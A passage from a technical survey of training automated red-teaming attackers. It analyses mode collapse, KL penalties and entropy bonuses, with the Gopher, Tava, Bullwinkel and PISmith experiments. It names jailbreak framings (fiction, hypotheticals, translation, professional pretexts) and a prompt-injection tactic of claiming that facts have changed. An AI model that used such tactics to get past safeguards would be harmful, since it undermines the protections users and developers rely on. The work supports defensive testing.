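*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) gives this as the reason attackers trained only for toxicity end up producing one high-scoring prompt. Starting from a model with varied outputs doesn't prevent the collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective makes no reference to the starting model, so it doesn't reward keeping that model's variety.

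When several attacks tie for the highest reward, any split between them gives the same *J*. Variety then costs nothing, but it earns nothing either. In practice, training tends to pick a favorite anyway. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the reason for an idealized learner that has one adjustable weight per outcome and takes very small steps. If *p* is the probability of a strategy and *a* is its advantage, the gap between strategies A and B changes over time as

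d/d*t* log(*p*ᴀ / *p*ʙ) = *p*ᴀ *a*ᴀ − *p*ʙ *a*ʙ

The advantage is multiplied by the probability because a strategy can receive credit only when the attacker uses it. A common strategy therefore receives more credit than a rare one that works equally well.

Suppose A and B always succeed and C always fails, and the attacker starts by using them 10%, 5% and 85% of the time. The average reward is 0.15, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.85. The push on A is 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085, and the push on B is half that. Following the equation forward gives these results:

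| Overall success rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (start) | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 50% | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| 90% | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Although B never fails, the attacker uses it less at the end than at the start. A's lead over B grows from 2:1 to more than 20:1. The gap keeps widening after that, but more and more slowly, because the advantage of both strategies shrinks toward zero as failures disappear.

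Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is true of their idealized learner, but a language model shares its weights across all its attacks, so an update for A may also help or hurt B. Their proof covers only the plain expected reward, although they write that the equation holds whatever entropy bonus or KL penalty the designer uses. Adding either term changes the objective. Their evidence that the effect survives in practice comes partly from a simple grid with four equally rewarding regions, where GRPO concentrated most of its visits on one region even with some extra randomness to encourage exploration.

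### What a KL penalty changes

Most designers do add a KL penalty, and that changes the optimum. The objective becomes

*J* = Σₓ π(*x*) *R*(*x*) − β Σₓ π(*x*) log( π(*x*) / π₀(*x*) )

where π₀ is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. A short derivation, which appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) among other places, finds the best policy exactly.

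1. Define a new distribution π\*, in which each attack's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(*R*(*x*)/β) and then divided by a constant *Z*, so that everything adds up to 1: π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*R*(*x*)/β) / *Z*.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get *R*(*x*) = β log π\*(*x*) − β log π₀(*x*) + β log *Z*.
3. Substitute this into *J*. The terms with π₀ cancel, leaving *J* = β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

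The first term does not depend on the attacker. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π\* are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is unique. Dividing one attack's probability by another's removes *Z*:

π\*(*x*) / π\*(*y*) = [ π₀(*x*) / π₀(*y*) ] × exp( (*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)) / β )

For example, an attacker might have three strategies, with rewards of 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C. Before training, it uses A 1% of the time, B 9% and C 90%.

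| Penalty | A | B | C | Average reward | Chance that two attacks use different strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 9% | 90% | 0.35 | 18% |
| β = 1 | 2% | 14% | 84% | 0.38 | 27% |
| β = 0.1 | 22% | 73% | 5% | 0.80 | 42% |
| β = 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 0.89 | 11% |

With a strong penalty, the attacker barely changes. With β = 0.1, it mostly uses B, which is worse than A but was nine times as common before training. With β = 0.02, it mostly uses A, although A is only slightly better. Variety rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, because the untrained attacker already relied mostly on one poor strategy.

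No row in the table shows an attempt to cover all three strategies. A and B have equal shares when β is about 0.046, but only because A's higher reward happens to cancel B's higher starting share at that value. C's share is then about 0.01%. No value of β gives all three equal shares.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, identify two problems in the ratio formula. The first is that the ratio of two outputs' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 0.1, by 148 at β = 0.02, and by nearly 500 million at β = 0.005. Because the formula depends only on reward divided by β, a developer who stretches the reward scale to separate severe failures from mild ones makes collapse worse unless they also raise β.

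The other problem arises when two strategies earn equal rewards. The exponential is then 1, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. If A and B both earned 0.9, the optimum would contain nine times as much B as A however weak the penalty, as long as β stayed above zero. This case is common in red teaming because a yes-or-no judge gives the same reward to every strategy that always works.

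The penalty holds the attacker near texts that the reference model already favored, whether or not those texts expose different weaknesses. This is often desirable in ordinary fine-tuning, where the starting model behaves well and the designer wants to keep it that way. *PISmith* argues that red teaming is different because the attacker starts from a general-purpose model without knowledge of effective attacks and has to move far from it to find any. The penalty still helps keep attacks readable, but it does not encourage novelty.

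*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the same formula as a guarantee against mode collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every option that the reference model does. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With β = 0.02 in the example, the attacker uses strategy C only about once in 126 billion attacks, so a developer who samples a million attacks will almost certainly never see it.

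### The attacker that asked about invisibility

In the best-known early case, reported by Perez and colleagues, a Gopher attacker trained with the weakest KL penalty used the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions. It had learned to ask, in many slightly different ways, what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The researchers removed exact duplicates before counting, so the raw output may have been even more repetitive.

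The question about invisibility looks harmless, and finding that it reliably provoked the chatbot was a real discovery. But once the developers know about it, they learn very little from each further version. When the penalty was reduced from the middle setting to the weakest, the share of offensive questions stayed at about 19%, while the share of offensive replies rose from 28% to 42%. Most of that increase probably came from repeating a question that worked.

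The formula for the optimum also helps explain why such small changes in the penalty had such large effects. Substituting the Gopher reward, −log(1 − *r*), into exp(*R*/β) gives (1 − *r*) to the power −1/β, where *r* is the judge's score. Raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies an attack's probability, relative to the others, by 10 to the power 1/β:

| Penalty | β | Relative gain from raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.99 |
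|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.67 | 32 times |
| Middle | 0.54 | 72 times |
| Weakest | 0.43 | 215 times |

Real training stops before reaching the optimum, so these factors show only how strongly the objective pulls. Still, that pull grows almost sevenfold over a range of settings that seems modest.

### A replication with current methods

The Gopher experiment reported only one run at each penalty strength. In November 2026, Tava published a more careful test in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Tava set out to reproduce the narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported with GRPO, but rewarded only success.

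The attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals. Its instructions suggested no strategies. A classifier judged the target's replies, and an attack earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. After every second attacker update, Tava also trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked. Each of the three runs used a different random seed and had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates. The KL weight was only 0.005.

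Unstable training can also cause narrowing, so the design limited the size of each update, raised the learning rate gradually and removed a known bias toward long texts. It also included rules for stopping a run if the attacker broke down, but no run triggered them.

To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other goals after every update. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The share of diversity that remains is the average distance between attacks on the same goal, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker, so a value of 1 means no change. Under the plan set before training, the loss counted as real only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective.

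| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Diversity after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Diversity after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Diversity after 24 updates, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First attack succeeds, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attack succeeds, after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

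All three runs met the standard at the last check but failed it at the two earlier ones. Success in this table is measured against the original, untrained target, so it reflects what the attacker had learned, not how the target had changed. By the end, at least one of eight attacks succeeded on each of the 26 goals.

Diversity did not fall steadily. In run 1 it jumped to 1.41 after a single update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second update. The example with strategies A, B and C suggests that this may happen because an attacker that starts out stuck on a failing approach becomes more varied for a while as it moves away from it. Diversity in run 1 later fell to 0.66, recovered to 0.83 two updates later, and then fell again. A developer who checked diversity only once, early on, could easily have concluded that training was making the attacker more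 creative.

The mix of strategies changed too. An automatic labeler sorted successful attacks into seven families. Presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. Asking for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 65% of the untrained attacker's successes to 16%. The final mix differed between runs. In the last update, one family produced 79% of run 1's successes, while most of run 3's were spread across four families, with none above 32%. By the distance measure, these two runs had lost about the same amount of diversity.

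The evidence has several weaknesses. Tava decided to end training partly for budget reasons, but only after seeing that the confidence intervals in all three runs had dropped below 0.75, and stopping at a favorable moment makes results look firmer than they are. The final check was not fully independent, because between 47% and 74% of its texts also appeared in the preceding measurement. The attacks also grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer texts tend to be closer together by this measure. Comparing texts of similar length shrinks the loss from about 38% to about 30%, and the confidence intervals then extend above 0.75 but remain below 1.

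Three runs on the same 26 goals are also not enough to tell how much the result would vary with other goals, models or judges, and nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand. The data still best support a substantial loss of diversity, because it appeared in every run and on at least 22 of the 25 goals that allowed a comparison. The experiment could not identify the cause, because every run used the same reward and the target was changing throughout.

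### Where the narrowing begins

A follow-up by the same researcher, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), considered six possible causes of the drop in attacker diversity: the target's adaptation, a built-in difference in how well attacks work, the reward's reinforcement of successes, the limit on how many attacks enter each update, the size of the updates, and the diversity measure itself. Tava ran three versions of the experiment with one seed each and reanalyzed records from the three earlier runs.

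| After training | Target trained too | Target frozen | Target trained too, half the attacker's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Diversity after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen target than against one being trained, which is evidence against the idea that attackers narrow because the target keeps removing their options. Training the target seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six updates, perhaps because a changing target keeps the attacker searching, but both attackers ended up almost equally narrow.

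Halving the learning rate further delayed the loss of diversity but didn't prevent it. That attacker was also less successful, so some of its remaining diversity may just reflect slower progress. Limiting the number of attacks per update made almost no difference, because the randomly selected attacks were nearly as varied as the full set. Part of the fall in diversity is an artifact of the measure, since adjusting for length raised the final values by 0.05 to 0.14.

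Another possible cause was the large advantage GRPO gives to a lone success in its group, which could have given a few lucky attacks too much influence. In the earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage at first and only 2% to 8% by the end, yet diversity kept falling.

That leaves the reward and the differences in success that it acts on. In all 72 updates of the earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks on the same goals. Training pushes the attacker toward its successes, so each update pushed it toward a narrower group of attacks. In the first 12 updates, an attack was also 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous batch had succeeded. This advantage was about the same whether the target was frozen or changing.

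The clearest sign of collapse was that the attacks began the same way. With a changing target, a single four-word opening appeared in 83% to 88% of training attacks by the last four updates. Late in training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the rest succeeded 52% of the time. The rest were still good attacks that a developer would have wanted to see. But at a KL weight of 0.005, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the more successful attacks by nearly 500 million at the optimum.

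The records also show that attacks can collapse at one level while staying varied at another. Measured by shared three-word sequences, the attacks were as varied at the end as at the beginning, even though most of them opened with the same words. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of strategies became more even, but attacks of the same family on the same goal became more similar, with the average distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130. Counting strategy families alone would have suggested that this attacker was becoming more varied.

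These findings fit the theory, but they are associations. Tava did not measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely, and in the earlier runs a family that did well in one update did not reliably grow in the next. Practice may also explain part of the gap between openings, since an attacker that uses one opening constantly may get better at using it. Chance is also a concern because each version was run with only one seed. Two versions with identical settings for the first two updates differed by 0.16 in diversity after those updates. The most direct test would be to change only the reward, for example by giving the attacker credit for differences between attacks on the same goal.

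## What an entropy bonus does and does not do

An entropy bonus rewards an attacker for being less predictable, so it is an obvious remedy for one that repeats itself. Reinforcement learning researchers have used entropy bonuses since 1991. The bonus works well in robotics and video games, but Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, found little or no gain from it in language models. The evidence from red teaming is mixed. The bonus can help an attacker find its first successes against a strong defense, but it does little to keep the attacker's strategies varied after that.

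### Two ways to add randomness to the objective

The quantity −log π(*x*) measures how surprising an attack is. It is 0 for an attack that the attacker always writes, 2.3 for one that it writes once in ten attempts, and 9.2 for one that it writes once in 10,000. Entropy is the average surprise:

*H*(π) = E[ −log π(*x*) ] = −Σₓ π(*x*) log π(*x*)

An attacker that chooses evenly among four texts has an entropy *H* of log 4, or about 1.39. For any attacker, exp(*H*) is the number of equally likely texts that would give the same entropy.

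No program can add this up over every possible text, so in practice it works with the entropy of each token:

*H*ₜ = −Σᵥ π(*v* | *s*ₜ) log π(*v* | *s*ₜ)

Here *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy of the whole text is the expected sum of its token entropies. Researchers usually report the average per token, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. Even a small average can add up to a lot of uncertainty over a whole text. An average of 1.0 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at each position, which over 50 tokens is equivalent to choosing among 5 sextillion equally likely texts.

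A designer can add the bonus to the reward. Hong and colleagues did this in the experiment that produced the 196 "toxic" replies, giving each attack

*R*(*x*) − *c* log π(*x*)

where *c* is the weight of the bonus. With their weight of 0.01, an attack that the attacker writes once in ten attempts earns an extra 0.023, and one that it writes once in 10,000 earns an extra 0.092.

The other option is to put the entropy directly into the training objective, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, describe:

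*J* + *c* (1/*n*) Σₜ *H*ₜ

This version is less noisy because the program computes each *H*ₜ from all the token probabilities, not just that of the token the attacker picked. But it usually raises entropy only at the positions in the texts already sampled. Unlike the reward version, it doesn't credit an early token for opening up more choices later.

Published weights for the entropy bonus are hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues average the entropy over tokens, while Shen sums it, so for a 50-token attack the same weight can be 50 times as strong in Shen's setup.

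### The policy that the bonus favors

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, point out that an entropy bonus is a KL penalty in disguise. Suppose there are *N* possible texts, and the reference model *u* gives each of them a probability of 1/*N*. Then

KL(π ‖ *u*) = E[ log π(*x*) − log(1/*N*) ] = log *N* − *H*(π)

Since log *N* is a constant, maximizing E[ *R*(*x*) ] + *c* *H*(π) is the same as maximizing E[ *R*(*x*) ] − *c* KL(π ‖ *u*). The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(*R*(*x*)/*c*). Here all the reference probabilities are equal, so they drop out:

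π\*(*x*) = exp(*R*(*x*)/*c*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the same three strategies as before, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and for the moment only one text each, the best policy depends on *c* as follows:

| Weight of the bonus | A (0.9) | B (0.8) | C (0.3) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 41% | 37% | 22% | 0.73 |
| *c* = 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% | 0.87 |
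| *c* = 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.90 |

A KL penalty of strength 0.1 gave the three strategies shares of 22%, 73% and 5%, because the untrained attacker favored B. The entropy bonus doesn't depend on what the untrained attacker favored, and it gives strategies with equal rewards equal shares, which is an advantage with a yes-or-no judge.

*PISmith*, a method for attacking defenses against prompt injection, uses this difference. It splits the ordinary KL penalty into two parts:

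KL(π ‖ π₀) = −*H*(π) + *H*(π, π₀)

The last term is the cross-entropy, −Σₓ π(*x*) log π₀(*x*), which pushes the attacker toward texts that the reference model is likely to write. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.92 for an attack that the reference model writes once in 10,000 attempts and 0.23 for one that it writes once in ten. *PISmith* keeps the entropy term but drops the cross-entropy, so its attacker needs some other protection against gibberish.

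### The bonus counts wordings

Real strategies have many wordings, and the bonus treats each wording as a separate option. If a strategy has *n* phrasings that all earn the reward *R*, its total share is proportional to

*n* exp(*R*/*c*) = exp( (*R* + *c* log *n*) / *c* )

Having more phrasings therefore works like an extra reward of *c* log *n*. With *c* = 0.1, a slightly worse strategy can easily win this way:

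| Strategy | Phrasings | Judge's reward | Extra from phrasings | Total | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 3% |
| B | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.49 | 97% |

B is no more informative to a developer. It may just be wordier, with more places to swap one phrase for another. The bonus for having many versions can also outweigh success. The earlier attack with 20 pairs of interchangeable synonyms has about a million versions, which would add 1.39 to its reward. Even if every version failed, together they would make up 98% of the attacks when the only alternative was a single text that always succeeded.

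When each text uses exactly one strategy, its entropy splits into the entropy of the strategy and the entropy of the wording within that strategy:

*H*(π) = *H*(strategy) + *H*(wording | strategy)

The car chatbot had four weaknesses. An attacker that learned to use all four equally would gain log 4, or 1.39, in entropy. It would gain the same amount by choosing at random between two synonyms in each of two places. Swapping synonyms is far easier than finding three new weaknesses, and a typical attack has dozens of places to do it.

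If the designer calculated entropy over strategy labels instead of texts, the bonus could treat strategies equally however many phrasings each had, and A and B would again get 73% and 27%. Standard entropy bonuses do not do this because the algorithm has only token probabilities and no list of strategies.

### Is collapse a loss of entropy?

The case for using an entropy bonus against mode collapse depends on four claims: collapse is a loss of entropy, the bonus keeps entropy up, higher entropy produces new strategies, and new strategies reveal more failures.

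Entropy tends to fall during training. When Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, its average token entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero.

Their approximation for the effect of one update helps explain why. Reinforcing a token lowers the entropy *H*ₜ at its position if the token's probability was above exp(−*H*ₜ), and raises it if the probability was below. Suppose the model chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.33, so the threshold is 0.72. Reinforcing the common word makes the choice more predictable, and reinforcing the rare word makes it less predictable. But the model picks the common word nine times out of ten, so most successful texts contain it.

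However, token entropy can fall without a loss of strategies. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model whose token entropy collapsed while the variety of its reasoning strategies stayed high. Most tokens in any text are routine, so average entropy falls when a model learns to write them more confidently, even if it keeps all its strategies.

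Conversely, an attacker can collapse onto one strategy while its token entropy stays well above zero. The novel-writing attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained ended with an average token entropy of 1.02, equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at every position. It had collapsed in the sense that matters to a developer, but it could still introduce a novel in many different ways.

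### Keeping entropy up without producing gibberish

The second claim is true, but the bonus can easily raise entropy too far. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a bonus weight of 0.001 and had no trouble. With a weight of 0.005, the model's entropy had exploded by step 40. It was almost equally likely to start its answer with any word in its vocabulary, and it wrote mostly meaningless strings of tokens.

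The size of the vocabulary makes this possible. If only two words make sense at some position and the model always picks the first, splitting the probability evenly between them would raise the entropy from 0 to 0.69. Leaving 90% on the first word and spreading the other 10% evenly over 100,000 meaningless tokens would raise it to 1.48, so the bonus is about twice as large for nonsense as for a real choice.

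Mistakes also accumulate over a text. With a 10% chance of nonsense at each position, only about one 50-token attack in 200 would contain no nonsense. Even with a 1% chance, about 40% of attacks would contain some. *TRE* (2026) uses this kind of argument to explain why the bonus is better suited to video games, where a player might have about ten possible actions, than to language models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that one mistake also leads to more, because a strange word makes the next word harder to predict.

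Shen's analysis puts a limit on how much reward the bonus can cost. Let *N* be the number of possible texts and *M* the number that earn the highest reward. A policy that spread itself evenly over the best texts would earn the highest reward and have an entropy of log *M*. The policy that maximizes reward plus bonus must do at least as well in total, and its entropy cannot exceed log *N*. Its reward can therefore fall short of the maximum by at most

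*c* (log *N* − log *M*)

For texts of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, log *N* is about 576. If a trillion texts earned the highest reward, log *M* would be only 28. Even a weight as small as 0.001 could then lower the average reward by up to 0.55, more than half of its range from 0 to 1. The actual loss may be much smaller.

Shen also tested the bonus on an artificial problem with 100,000 possible actions. It helped when 10 or 15 of those actions were optimal, but not when only one or five were. Restricting the entropy calculation to the most probable actions helped even in those cases, because the bonus no longer rewarded the model for trying the many bad actions.

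*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) adds that the bonus disrupts routine tokens because it raises the entropy of every token. Most tokens in a model's reasoning have low entropy, and only a small fraction mark points where the reasoning could take a different direction. Raising entropy only at those points improved performance.

Jiang and colleagues combined the two restrictions. Their method considers only the most probable tokens, acts only at high-entropy positions, and aims to keep entropy near its starting level instead of maximizing it. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 44.5% for an ordinary bonus and 44.2% for no bonus. This modest gain supports the view that much of the randomness an ordinary bonus adds is useless.

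### An adaptive weight and a gate

*PISmith* deals with the same danger by changing the weight during training. A fixed bonus is especially risky at the start, when almost every attack fails. The rewards then provide little gradient, so the bonus dominates training and can turn attacks into gibberish. *PISmith* therefore switches the bonus off whenever average token entropy is above a cap. Below the cap, the weight depends on the attacker's current average reward *r*:

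*c*(*r*) = *c*ₗₒ + (*c*ₕᵢ − *c*ₗₒ) (τ − *r*) / τ  if *r* < τ, and *c*ₗₒ otherwise

Here *c*ₕᵢ and *c*ₗₒ are the highest and lowest weights, and τ is a threshold. An attacker that always fails gets the full bonus, and the weight falls steadily as the average reward rises to τ.

Bullwinkel and colleagues borrowed the scheme with different settings. They also applied the bonus only to the first five tokens of each attack, because the opening often determines the strategy.

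| | *PISmith* | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy cap | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Reward threshold | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight at an average reward of 0 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Weight at an average reward of 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.078 |
| Weight at an average reward of 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.055 |
| Weight at an average reward of 0.8 or more | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The adaptive version is still sensitive to its settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept entropy at a moderate level with a maximum weight of 0.1, but at 0.15 entropy exploded and the attacks became incoherent. The cap did not prevent this, perhaps because switching off the bonus doesn't repair an attacker that has already learned to write nonsense.

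### Balancing the updates instead

OPEFO, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, adds no bonus at all. It estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then strengthens the updates that raise it and weakens those that lower it. If the increases in a batch add up to *U* and the decreases to *D*, the method calculates

λ = (*D* − *U*) / (*D* + *U*)

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ. For example, if *U* = 1 and *D* = 3, then λ = 0.5. The increases grow to 1.5 and the decreases shrink to 1.5, so by this estimate they cancel out. Each update still pushes its token in the direction that the reward indicates, which makes the method less likely than a bonus to reward gibberish.

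OPEFO kept entropy steady and raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 52.4%, compared with 50.1% for the same training without it. With an ordinary entropy bonus weighted at 0.01, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps.

### New strategies or new words?

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether higher entropy brings new attack strategies. They trained three attackers for 200 steps each, changing only the method of entropy control. Each attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that sent a single message to GPT-4.1. After training, each wrote eight attacks for every test goal.

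| | No control | Entropy bonus (maximum 0.1) | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end of training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Successful attacks | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap between attacks (Self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus raised the attacker's entropy from the equivalent of 2.8 equally likely tokens per position to 5.0, and its attacks shared much less wording. But the distance between the attacks' meanings rose only from 0.30 to 0.34, and the success rate fell by more than ten percentage points.

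Sampled attacks for three goals give the same impression. Besides the usual novels, the attacker trained with the bonus used documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consulting assignments. Bullwinkel and colleagues count these as variations on one strategy, which hides a harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting.

That judgment depends on how finely one divides strategies. If a target had learned to refuse requests from novelists but not from people designing a security course, the new settings would expose a separate weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this, and their samples are small. Still, nearly doubling the effective number of tokens at each position produced only a few new settings, which is little gain if the aim was to find new approaches.

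OPEFO changed even less. Token entropy stayed in a stable range and the attacks succeeded as often as before, but the attacker still wrote mainly about novels. The balancing coefficient λ never went much beyond ±0.12, so the entropy-lowering and entropy-raising updates never differed in strength by more than about 27%. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that OPEFO had little to correct. Their KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, may already have partly stabilized entropy, since it contains an entropy term of its own.

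However, the small coefficient is weaker evidence than it seems, because in Xu and colleagues' mathematics experiments the coefficient averaged only about 0.001 and OPEFO still changed the results. The sampled attacks are more convincing, because an attacker with stable token entropy relied on the same pretext as one with no entropy control.

Each condition in this comparison has only one attacker, so small differences, such as Self-BLEU scores of 0.42 and 0.38, may be due to chance. The drop in success and the rise in entropy are large enough to take more seriously. The conclusion also makes sense in theory, because GRPO rewards any pretext that works reliably, and neither the bonus nor OPEFO favors a new strategy over a new wording of the same one.

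### More randomness does not always find more solutions

Even if the bonus produces new strategies, they help a developer only if they work. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured diversity over all eight attacks on each goal, including those that failed. On average, 6.7 of the eight succeeded without entropy control and 5.9 with the bonus, so some of the added diversity may come from failed attacks. Comparing only successful attacks would have been a better test, and counting the separate fixes they required would have been better still.

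The effect on exploration can be measured more clearly in mathematics, because a program can check whether any of several answers is correct. Xu and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at each problem and measured the share of problems it solved at least once. On all four sets of problems tested, this share was lower for models trained with an entropy bonus than for those trained with ordinary GRPO. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, it was 50.1% with the bonus and 59.8% without. The success rate of a single attempt on the same problems was higher with the bonus, at 31.7% compared with 26.7%. The bonus therefore improved average accuracy on AIME24 but reduced the range of problems the model could solve in 32 attempts, whereas extra exploration is meant to widen that range.

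These results are noisy. The bonus-trained model solved 46.9% of AIME24 problems with eight attempts but only 43.9% with 16, even though extra attempts can't lower its true success rate. Still, scores fell on every set of problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more entropy automatically means broader coverage.

The effect of an entropy bonus probably depends on how many good solutions exist. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a bonus helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many possible solutions, but hurt on MATH500, a set of math problems with less varied solutions. Its explanation is that the bonus trades correctness for diversity, which is worthwhile only when there are many correct solutions. By the same reasoning, a bonus should help a red-teamer most when the target has many different weaknesses. A well-defended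 target may have only a few, and a more random attacker could waste most of its attempts.

### Finding the first success

*PISmith* found that a bonus can be extremely useful against a strong defense, which seems to contradict both that reasoning and Shen's test. Its main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The attacker had 4 billion parameters and trained on only 100 cases, making 15 attempts at each case in each of ten passes. Besides the entropy bonus, *PISmith* gives rare successes extra weight during training. Tests on 13 benchmarks compared attackers with and without each part:

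| Training method | Success on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty | 5% |
| Extra weight for successes, but no bonus | 9% |
| Bonus, but no extra weight | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

*PISmith* also removes the KL penalty, so the rise from 5% to 57% is not due to the bonus alone. The difference between 9% and 87% is better evidence of the bonus's effect, because the weaker version lacks only the bonus. A difference this large is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

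An attacker can collapse before it has learned anything worth repeating. Suppose it makes 15 varied attempts, each with an independent 2% chance of success. There is a 26% chance that at least one will work and give it something to learn from. Now suppose an early lucky success has taught the attacker to write 15 nearly identical texts. If these always succeed or fail together, all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing. It is stuck with what it copied from its first success, even if that text works on hardly any other case.

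In this situation, varied wording may be what the attacker needs, because a defense might block one version of an attack and miss another. Trying many versions can also reveal which details matter. The entropy bonus can therefore be useful without producing a new strategy, as long as it keeps the attempts different enough for some to succeed where others fail.

This may also explain the apparent conflict with Shen's result. In Shen's artificial problem, the bonus spread probability over 100,000 actions, almost all of them bad. *PISmith* starts from a model that already writes sensible text, and its cap of 0.5 stops the bonus well before every token becomes equally likely. The attacker therefore explores variations on plausible attacks, where successes are rare but much more common than among random token strings.

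But *PISmith* does not show that the bonus keeps strategies varied, because it reports success rates and training entropy, not the number of different weaknesses found. For the 13 benchmarks, the attacker's instructions also told it to claim that the relevant information had recently changed and to present the injected task as a necessary new step. The bonus could vary how the attacker did this, but the attacker had little reason to look for another approach. That may help explain why PISmith's attacks were poor training material in *PIPETTE*.

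### Staying varied afterwards

The adaptive bonus weakens once attacks start to succeed, and in *PISmith* it reaches its minimum when half the attacks work. This suits an attacker that only aims to succeed, because further exploration would reduce its success rate. For a developer who wants to find every weakness, the timing is wrong because mode collapse onto a successful strategy happens when rewards are high, which is when the bonus is weakest.

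Bullwinkel and colleagues' lowest weight was 0.01. If a bonus with that weight were applied to the entropy of whole texts, a 0.1 advantage in reward would still multiply a text's odds by about 22,000 at the optimum. A designer could reverse the schedule and increase the bonus as attacks become more successful. That would continue to reward variety, but the attacker could still earn the bonus by changing only the wording.

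The entropy bonus also depends only on the attacker's current probabilities, not on what the attacker has written before. Suppose an attacker chooses evenly among the same 100 attacks for 1,000 training steps. Its entropy is log 100, or about 4.6, at every step, so it receives the same bonus throughout, although it finds nothing new after the first few steps. Hong and colleagues draw this contrast between the entropy bonus and novelty rewards, which depend on a record of past attacks.

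Researchers tested the entropy bonus separately on a simple task in 2024. An attacker built on GPT-2 added a few words to the opening of a film review to get another GPT-2 model to continue it with toxic text. They ran each version with three random seeds and measured variety among the attacks that worked. Adding the bonus slightly increased the success rate and the distance between embeddings, but did not change the overlap in wording. Novelty rewards increased variety more, and combining them with the bonus worked better than using them alone.

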